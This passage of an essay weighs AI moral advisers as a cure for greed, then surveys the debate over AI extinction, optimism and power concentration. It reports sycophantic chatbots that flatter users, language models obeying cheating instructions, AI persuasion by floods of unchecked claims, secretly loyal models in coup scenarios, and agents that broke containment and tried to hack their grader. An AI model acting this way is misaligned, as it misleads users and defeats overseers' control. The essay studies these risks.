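| Helping others | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

For Martin, doubling the rent scores 1.6 and leaving it unchanged scores 0.9, so the machine recommends doubling it. For the kinder landlord, the scores are 0.2 and 2.3, so it recommends leaving the rent unchanged. The list has no entry for wealth, but Martin can enter his greed under "family" by telling himself that he is building up an inheritance.

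The rest of the system doesn't help the tenant much either. One part would point out that the decision involves fairness, which Martin already knows. Another would track his choices and adjust the weights to match. If he keeps choosing his family's gain over other people's welfare, the system will give their welfare even less weight than he did, and its next recommendation may be greedier.

The machine could help a different landlord, a decent man who has slept only four hours, has just argued with his tenant about a broken boiler, and is about to raise her rent in a temper. It could tell him that he is tired and remind him that he usually cares about treating people fairly. He might wait until the next day and then decide not to raise the rent.

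### An adviser loyal to the wrong principles

Klincewicz illustrates this objection with John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. John may sincerely give fairness the highest possible weight. But when he gets the machine's advice that fairness requires a report, he will tell himself that Chinese people are different and that fairness does not apply to them in the same way. Martin could likewise give fairness a weight of 1 and still double the rent if he thinks a fair rent is whatever the market will bear.

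Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser has the same weakness in a simpler form, because the user supplies its principles. It resembles an impartial observer in that it has no emotions, favours nobody unless its user tells it to, and gives the same advice whenever the facts and principles are the same. But if Martin's principles are to obey the law and look after his own family first, the adviser will apply them to the rent more consistently than he could.

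Giubilini and Savulescu do set limits. For example, moral experts would program the machine never to advise killing or stealing. Those limits would still allow a lawful rent rise. A stricter rule, such as never profiting from another person's need, would apply to Martin but also to every baker and dentist. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that deciding which limits to set means taking a moral position, which the design was supposed to leave to the user. Without limits, they say, the machine risks becoming an "echo chamber" for its user's existing beliefs.

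In reply, Giubilini and Savulescu hope that advice will make people reconsider their principles. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be more altruistic. The machine advises him to donate most of his disposable income, and he may then think harder about how altruistic he wants to be. Similarly, if Martin says that he always charges the market rent, the machine might advise him to double the rent of a retired friend who has lived in one of his flats for 20 years. He might recoil and find that he never believed in the principle, or he might just make an exception for friends.

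The design is most useful to people whose principles are better than their conduct. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic who wants to live by Church teaching, but is unsure how to apply it, using an adviser set up by Catholic experts. If Martin were such a Catholic, its advice might be much stricter than the standards he applies to himself. But he would have to choose that version, and he could instead choose one set up by a landlords' association.

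Liu and colleagues compare this with the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest whose views he already knows, he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the priest. They also doubt that people have one fixed set of principles to give the machine. Martin might weight other people's welfare at 0.3 on an ordinary day and at 0.8 on the day after his mother lost her home, and it is not obvious which figure reflects his real principles.

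### A machine that argues back

Klincewicz wanted a machine that could tell its users they were wrong. It would recommend an act, justify it using established theories such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and answer objections. Klincewicz admits that a racist user would probably still prefer his racist beliefs, but the user could no longer pretend that they fitted with the rest of his morality. There is also a small chance that he would trust the machine enough to follow its advice.

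A utilitarian argument against Martin is easy to write. Doubling the rent does far more harm than good, because another £600 a month makes almost no difference to a man with ten flats, while losing her home would be a disaster for the tenant and her son. If Martin answers that he has a right to the market rent, the machine can reply that having a right to do something does not make it right.

Greed is harder to argue against than racism, though, because hardly any respectable ethical theory says that Chinese people count for less, while several defend a landlord's right to set his own rent. Klincewicz suggests that the machine might choose the theory closest to its user's own outlook. Martin, who believes strongly in property rights, could then receive a very good argument for doubling the rent. The engineers could prevent this by choosing the theory themselves, but they would then be teaching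 millions of users their own ethics.

Klincewicz thinks arguing with people in this way is not disrespectful, because persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves the decision to them. But he accepts that some persuasion works by bypassing thought, as when a speaker tries to overwhelm someone with relevant facts. His own plan relies partly on people trusting machines more than the machines deserve. That trust would help Martin's machine change his mind, but it would also help a machine designed to persuade him to buy more flats.

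### Questions instead of answers

Lara and Deckers's machine would first ask Martin what he thinks he should do, and why. If he says that £1,200 is what everybody charges, it can check local rents and tell him that the average is £950. If he says the new rent is fair, it can ask what he means by that. If he says that landlords who undercharge go bankrupt, it can remind him that he has no mortgage. It would also point out contradictions, tell him when most people would disagree, and warn him if he was too tired to think clearly. Once he had decided, it would help him carry out the decision, whatever it was.

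Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, think this is the most promising design. They distinguish taking someone's word for something, as when a friend tells you it is raining, from seeing it for yourself after the friend points at the window. They want advisers that help people see moral reasons for themselves. If a machine merely tells Martin to leave this rent alone, he learns nothing that would help him decide whether to return a deposit next month. But if he comes to see why it matters that the tenant has nowhere else to go, he may apply the same reason to the deposit.

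They also worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. People who always follow a moral adviser might get worse at noticing when somebody needs help, just as people who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. If the adviser then broke down, they would be no better than before they had it, and perhaps worse. The danger is greatest with machines that issue recommendations, but any adviser could encourage deskilling if users treat it as an authority. Even a question, such as "Are you sure you want to double the rent?", can work as an instruction.

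This fear is plausible, but so far the argument for it rests on a comparison. Landes and colleagues cite research on navigation, and losing the ability to read a map may be a poor guide to losing the ability to recognise cruelty. Calculators have made people worse at long division without making accountants worse at judging whether a company is solvent.

The tenant might not prefer insight to obedience, either. She keeps her home if Martin follows a machine without understanding it, but not if he thinks deeply and still decides to double the rent. Landes and colleagues reply that consequences matter less when judging whether someone has become a better person. They are right about enhancement, which is a reason to judge an adviser's effect on Martin separately from its effect on his tenants.

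A Socratic adviser could also make Martin better at defending himself. After an hour of questions, he would know which of his arguments were weak and could replace them. People who reason well often use that skill to defend conclusions they reached for other reasons. Liu and colleagues note that education and general knowledge do not stop people from doing this in politics, and they expect people to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest.

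Until recently, nobody had tested whether real AI systems could serve as moral advisers. In 2025, Galatolo and colleagues criticized the philosophical proposals for remaining theoretical and built a test of moral reasoning for openly available language models. The models' performance varied widely, and they had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means working out the most plausible interpretation when the facts and rules do not settle the matter. A Socratic adviser would need to do this constantly, since a value such as fairness does not specify what to do about rent. The test did not include the leading commercial models, which have since become much better at reasoning generally.

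### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even with a perfect adviser, Martin might say he knows he shouldn't double the rent and then double it. Liu and colleagues observe that an adviser gives people no incentive to follow its advice. Lara and Deckers concede that their machine mainly corrects mistakes in thinking and would not directly strengthen a weak will. They hope it might do so indirectly, because people sometimes change what they care about when they hear a good argument. It might also use virtual reality to show Martin what the move would be like for the tenant's son.

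Philosophers have disagreed about the power of argument since ancient Greece, and Martin's case cannot settle the question. Experiments can at least show whether talking with an AI changes what people do when money is at stake.

### Conversations that raised money

The most encouraging result comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid people in an online study a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,019 chatted with one of 18 professional fundraisers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Another 341 had a conversation unrelated to politics or the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

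People who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7p more than those who had the unrelated conversation, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who did gave more. The fundraisers had good reason to try hard, since the researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000.

So a machine can move people to act against their financial interest, at least slightly. But the donors had only just received the money and may hardly have thought of it as theirs, whereas Martin has to give up £7,200 a year that he has started to count on. Claude had also been instructed to obtain a donation, and nobody had asked it for help with a decision, so it was not an adviser in the philosophers' sense.

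The other experiments in the same project suggest how it succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems argue for political policies against ordinary people, fundraisers and champion debaters, and the AI changed more minds than any of these groups. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. That counts in favour of Klincewicz's hope that machines might reach people who would not listen to other people.

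But the AI systems seem to have won mainly by making so many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, the number fell to about 12 and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. This method is uncomfortably close to the flood of facts that Klincewicz counted as manipulation. It could presumably also persuade Martin's tenant that the new rent is reasonable.

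The effect on donations also faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers invited the donors to make a new donation decision. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than people who had talked to a fundraiser, but the margin of error ran from 2.2p less to 5p more. In the political experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. It was still distinguishable from zero, while the human persuaders' effect was not.

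In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI system that mediated between members of small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants wrote down their opinions, the AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, and it revised the draft after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

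This kind of mediation might help Martin and his tenants agree on a rent. But it relies on both sides being willing to state their views and listen, and Martin doesn't need his tenants' agreement. The researchers also measured whether people agreed with one another, and a group can agree on something selfish at the expense of outsiders.

### Advice to cheat and machines that cheat for others

People often cheat for profit when a machine makes it easier. In Köbis's die-rolling experiments, more people cheated when they could instruct an AI without clearly spelling out the cheating. Roughly three-quarters stayed honest when they had to give the AI explicit rules for what to report, and about half did when they chose the examples it would learn from. Cheating was most common when they gave it only a vague goal.

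Human go-betweens in these experiments often refused instructions to cheat, while language models usually obeyed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews this research, predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users. Martin might feel awkward telling a cleaner to her face that her rent has doubled, but if he tells an AI letting agent to maximise his income, it may double her rent without him knowing who she is.

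*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that tested moral advice more directly. Each of 1,572 people read a piece of advice, then rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Some read advice to be honest and others read advice to lie, written by either a person or GPT-2, an early language model. One of GPT-2's texts, which appears in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), included the claim that it would be "in your best interest to be dishonest".

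In an experiment that Margarita Leib and her colleagues published in 2024, advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This was true whether a human or a machine had written the advice, and telling people that it came from an AI made no difference. If this pattern is general, moral advisers have a serious handicap, because they can make people behave worse but not better.

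This result may not generalize. A short text from GPT-2 is weak advice by today's standards, and Hackenburg's participants gave away real money after ten minutes with a much better model. The tasks also offered different rewards, since a donor can feel proud of helping a child, while someone who honestly reports a low die roll gains only a clear conscience.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

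Most people who ask an AI for moral advice use an ordinary chatbot rather than a system designed by philosophers, and companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot is too agreeable.

The researchers first gave 11 leading models thousands of questions about personal behaviour. The models approved of the user's behaviour about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models said in 51 per cent of cases that the writer had done nothing wrong. The Decoder describes one exchange in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins.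 The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng's team then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. In another, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI set up to be either flattering or candid. After talking to the flattering AI, people were about 25 per cent more sure that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 62 and 28 per cent. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person less often.

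People still rated the flattering AI's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering. Liu and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that an adviser which learned from users' reactions would end up cheering them on. Martin could have bought a Socratic adviser and slowly made it flatter him by rating its awkward questions badly.

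Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the paper in *Science* under the same title, adding a third experiment and bringing the number of participants to 2,405. The results held up, but they are based on what participants said they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether the participants apologised.

The two experiments from 2025 compared a flattering AI with a candid one, but neither included a group that had no conversation at all. The flattering AI may have made people less willing to apologise, the candid one may have made them more willing, or both. If the candid AI did make people more willing, then an adviser that tells people they were wrong can do some good, provided they keep using it.

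### Moral ratings two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, make the boldest claim about how long a chatbot's influence lasts. In a Hong Kong laboratory, they showed 53 young adults eight mildly immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. For each event, participants rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the event again. The chatbot secretly tried to change their ratings of four events. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

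The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose between the two at random.

| Conversation | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

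Five minutes of conversation seems to have changed people's judgement for at least two weeks, though regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a student's settled opinion of an event is 6.5, but her rating on any given day can be up to a point higher or lower, depending on her mood. If she first rates it 7.5, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she will probably give a lower rating, even if the chatbot did not influence her. Low first ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

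This effect could be large. The average first rating was about 6.06. If ratings two weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6, which is a guess, high and low ratings would on average move 40 per cent of the way back towards that average without any persuasion. The strict group would then rise by about 1.15 points and the lenient group would fall by about 0.57. The actual changes were a rise of 1.48 and a fall of 0.67.

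The neutral conversations alone do not rule out regression to the mean, because they mix events with high and low initial ratings, so the falls and rises cancel out. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. It counted a fall from 8 to 7 as a success for the chatbot after a persuasive chat, but as a negative number after a neutral one, so regression from high ratings widened the gap between the two.

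Teng and colleagues report in their supplement that they ruled out the problem. They split the neutral conversations by whether the initial rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the matching persuasive conversations. Immediately after the chat, ratings had changed only in the persuasive conversations. This is fairly good evidence that the arguments had an immediate effect, although participants may have remembered the rating they gave five minutes earlier and repeated it after a neutral chat.

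The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while those in the leniency condition stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as lasting persuasion. But if ratings in the leniency condition had already fallen, the later fall in the neutral condition narrowed the gap between the two conditions. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would have to compare the change from the first rating to the last in events that started equally high. Instead, they tested the two intervals separately. Low ratings in the neutral condition also drifted upwards, and the difference between the conditions was not significant.

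The chatbot had little effect on how severely people thought the wrongdoer should be punished, which suggests it had not deeply changed their view of the events. Because the neutral chats were about other subjects, it is unclear how much of the immediate change came from the chatbot's arguments and how much from thinking about the event for five minutes. A larger study could settle most of this by choosing the direction at random for every event, regardless of the first rating.

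### What a lasting fall in greed would look like

A person's moral ratings, actions and character can each change without the others. After a conversation about housing, Martin might rate rent rises as more immoral and still double this tenant's rent. Or the conversation might move him to leave this tenant's rent alone, but he might double another tenant's in the spring. He would have become less greedy only if he wanted less in general and continued to want less without the AI.

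Teng's team measured ratings, and Cheng's measured intentions. Hackenburg, Köbis and Leib measured single acts with money at stake, which are closer to greed, but a person can be generous or dishonest once for many reasons. No study appears to have measured a lasting fall in greed in people who used an AI adviser. Hackenburg's follow-up, which included a new donation decision, comes closest, and it found no lasting effect on giving.

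That is weak evidence against moral advisers, because nobody in these experiments had one for longer than a few conversations. People don't usually expect one talk with a priest or a parent to change someone's character either. If advisers work at all, they probably influence people through repeated conversations, as flatterers would.

A proper test would be slow but not especially difficult. Researchers could recruit 1,200 people who score highly on the Dutch greed questionnaire and divide them at random into three groups of about 400. For six months, one group would use a Socratic adviser, one an ordinary chatbot and one neither. Six months after losing access to the chatbots, everyone would answer the questionnaire again and divide some real money with a stranger, without knowing that the two tasks were connected. With groups of this size, the researchers would have roughly an 80 per cent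 chance of detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

The hardest part of such a study might be recruiting people like Martin. Those who volunteer for a study of moral advice are probably already uneasy about their conduct, and an adviser may work better on them than on other people. Paying participants generously would help by giving greedy people a reason to join.

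## Outcomes between paradise and extinction: the debate since 2023

A cure for greed would matter most if it worked on the people who run the leading AI companies. In May 2023 three of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text. Geoffrey Hinton also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post from the same day, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but that Meta's did not.

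The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how people would die, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 95 per cent. It did not oblige anyone to stop building AI, and the three chief executives continued building it.

### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Training a system towards one goal can also give it a different one. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, a machine trained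 to please its users might come to pursue some substitute for human approval that it could get more easily without humans.

MIRI breaks the argument into four claims: AI will not stop at human ability, a superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a machine that powerful with the wrong goals will be lethal. To support the first, it points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company that wants a bigger AI can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

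The conclusion also requires that engineers get no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't get one, because engineers can safely test only machines too weak to take over, and the first machine strong enough to do so may behave differently.

The claim about wrong goals is the most disputed. In January 2026 Amodei criticised pessimists for what he called a hidden assumption, that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion that nobody had hidden. Both can be partly right, since a carefully argued conclusion can still turn out to be false of the systems companies build.

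Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Minsky had imagined a machine using up the Earth to solve this problem, but that did not happen. That summer, however, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the program grading them. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

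This argument doesn't require anyone to be greedy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but one of them, nobody knows which, will blow up and kill everyone. A greedy climber keeps going for the money, but one who doesn't care about money may also keep going if he expects someone else to reach the fatal rung anyway.

Their remedy is an international treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now, and enforce the treaty against any country that refused to join.

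### The case for a good outcome

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is the most careful of the recent optimistic forecasts. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system cleverer than a Nobel laureate. He thought they could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. He allowed for delays that no intelligence can remove, such as waiting to see whether a drug works in a living body.

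He was less confident about poverty, partly because corruption and poverty reinforce each other. He also saw no strong reason to expect AI by itself to favour democracy or peace. He thought democratic countries would have to get ahead and use their lead to bring others into a coalition.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman was more relaxed. He wrote that the take-off had already started and would feel manageable, because people would get used to each wonder before the next arrived. He said companies should first solve the alignment problem, which means ensuring that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He also wrote that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were games people play because they have enough to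 eat.

Either forecast can come true only if engineers make the machines reliably do what people want before the machines are too powerful to correct, and if governments and owners share the benefits. Altman and Amodei assume that people will behave about as well as they have in the better-run democracies. Neither expects AI to remove greed, which makes their forecasts easier to believe than Gawdat's, but greedy people could still prevent those forecasts from coming true.

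Both men have since become more cautious. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That November Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports his reasoning that people could lose control of even an AI that fully shares human values if it were too far beyond their understanding. This goes further than his 2025 essay, in which solving alignment would have been enough.

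### What researchers and forecasters expect

Experts in surveys give much lower figures than Yudkowsky's, though the answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Random subsets answered different versions of the extinction question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

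| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years | 5% |
| Other AI researchers in the same survey | Autumn 2023 | The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome, with no time limit | 10% |
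| AI specialists in the tournament | Summer and autumn 2022 | The chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Summer and autumn 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

The mean answer to the first question was 14.4 per cent, almost three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The second question's median was twice as high as the first's, which is odd because the second question covers only one way AI could cause disaster, though it has no deadline. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled estimate, so the wording influenced their answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

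The tournament's participants had months to read one another's arguments and could win prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. The specialists' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to know which to trust more. All these estimates were also made before AI systems began doing much of the work of building their successors.

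A single expert can give very different figures. MIRI quotes Hinton as calling 10 per cent over the next 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent.

Many respondents to Grace's survey saw both very good and very bad outcomes as real possibilities. Although 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

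### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject predictions of both paradise and extinction. They argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow adoption of those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for about 40 years, until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers to suit it. Hospitals and courts, likewise, will not hand a decision to an AI as soon as one capable of making it is released.

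Narayanan and Kapoor also think people confuse intelligence with power. A person gets power from tools, institutions and other people, and an AI would have to get it the same way. They expect that most human work will shift towards supervising AI systems, and that ordinary engineering methods, such as limiting what a system can access and keeping backups, will contain most failures.

On this view, greed is an old problem with familiar remedies. A company that cuts corners on safety does well only as long as somebody else suffers the consequences. In 2023 Cruise, a maker of self-driving taxis, lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the taxi business. Its more careful rival, Waymo, expanded. This didn't require either company to become less greedy, because customers and regulators could see the harm and respond to it.

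Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's specific predictions already look doubtful. They expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Yet in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, although the sums were tiny. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger challenge to their view, because the agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI improved its controls afterwards, which is how people have learned to make most technologies safe.

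The bigger threat to their argument is AI that builds AI. Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Software companies can adopt a new tool overnight, and an AI laboratory doesn't have to redesign a factory to use its own product. So the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may be long in every industry except AI, where speed is most dangerous.

### Losing influence without a revolt

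People could also lose control of AI systems even if those systems never disobey them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, people will have less influence, even if they keep all their legal rights.

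Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it ignores its workers and they strike, it soon runs out of money. Thirty years later, machines do almost all the work, taxes on wages bring in 5 per cent of revenue and taxes on a few AI companies bring in the rest. The government now has little to fear from a general strike and much more to fear from one of the companies threatening to move abroad. Citizens can still vote, but the companies can pay for better lobbying, write more convincing arguments and advise the officials who draft the laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers often give citizens little attention because they don't depend on taxing them.

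Nobody in this scenario has to be especially greedy. A manager replaces her staff because a competitor has replaced his, a customer buys the cheaper product, and a minister uses an AI to draft a law because it makes fewer mistakes. Each choice is sensible, and anyone who refused would lose out without changing the result.

People who don't work may have more political influence than the argument implies. In Britain, governments of both main parties have protected the state pension for years because pensioners vote in large numbers. But pensioners also have the support of workers, who expect to retire one day and are fond of their parents. If nobody worked, people would have no such support unless the machines cared about them, as Hinton hopes. People could also keep some influence by owning shares in the AI companies, but only if they got the shares before they lost the power to demand them.

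### Rule by the owners

A few people might take control deliberately. In a 2025 report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to come to work. Someone who controlled enough AI systems could manage without them. The head of a company might also have engineers make a model secretly loyal to him, so that it would serve him even after governments and armies had adopted it.

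Wealth could concentrate without a coup. In late 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can replace all labour, wealth will flow to those who start with the most and save the most, unless governments tax capital heavily. Suppose two owners each have £1 billion that earns 10 per cent a year. One reinvests 90 per cent of his earnings, and the other reinvests half and spends or gives away the rest. After 50 years the first has about 6.5 times as much as the second, or 87 per cent of their combined wealth.

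Greed matters more when a single owner has no rivals than in gradual disempowerment, where competition leaves a generous director little room to act on her generosity. An owner without rivals can do what he likes, so the outcome depends on his character. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by letting one well-meaning laboratory get far ahead. The lead would remove the pressure to cut corners, but everyone else would have to rely on the motives of the people who control the laboratory and of their successors.

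### Whose interests the forecasts serve

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, asks in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) who benefits when people argue about paradise and extinction. He observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. By warning that it could kill everyone, they present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to make it, a task that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few. The promise of paradise raises money in a similar way. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares that promise with nuclear fusion and mocks assurances that "utopia is just one round of investment away".

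O'Sullivan argues that governments meanwhile neglect people AI already harms. He mentions Amazon's warehouse workers, whose movements an algorithm monitors and directs, and residents of a largely Black neighbourhood in Memphis, who breathe fumes from the site of Musk's AI company.

His best evidence that money prevails comes from OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put humanity before profit, fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

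Even so, a forecast can benefit the person who makes it and still be correct. O'Sullivan's account fits a company that warns of extinction while raising money, but it fits MIRI badly, since MIRI wants governments to shut down the research such companies depend on. It also doesn't explain why Hinton signed the 2023 statement a few weeks after leaving Google.

O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "theatre" and argues that the real contest is over who can build the most profitable models. The delays of 2026 are a partial test of this claim. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said had hurt its competitive position. Two months later, around the time of its stock-market flotation, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These were real setbacks, but small ones for companies of this size, and a public safety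 failure might have hurt them more.

### MacAskill's narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the future would be close to the best possible one even if people avoided extinction, dictatorship and gradual disempowerment, and machines made everyone rich. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a society of great abundance could be a moral catastrophe, and that a really good future, which it calls eutopia, is a narrow target. A summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compares the problem with sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew could reach a large island by luck, but to reach a small one they would have to know where it is and want to go there.

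The argument depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose people have to get ten independent matters right, such as how they treat animals, whether conscious machines have rights, how they divide the resources of space and how much freedom they allow one another. If the value of the future is the product of all ten, getting each one 90 per cent right gives 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent of the possible value. Getting nine perfectly right and one only 10 per cent right gives 10 per cent of the possible value.

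If the parts were added instead of multiplied, the ten scores of 90 per cent would give a future worth 90 per cent. Multiplying makes sense when one failure spoils everything else. For example, if a society's wealth depends on the labour of billions of suffering digital minds, its citizens' comfort hardly makes up for that suffering. But dull architecture doesn't make excellent medicine less valuable. Some parts should probably be multiplied and others added, so the range of good futures may be wider than the example suggests.

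*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out the worst cases. Because it multiplies numbers between zero and one, it cannot give a negative value to a future full of torture, which would be worse than an empty one. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible future's value must be bleak. Our own world without its harm and pain might be such a future, and most people would be delighted to live there.

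MacAskill (2025) concludes in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the futures in which people survive deserves about as much priority as survival itself. If humanity had an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, the future would be worth 8 per cent of that value in expectation. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent. It would rise to 80 per cent if any surviving future were as good as possible, though achieving that is probably much harder.

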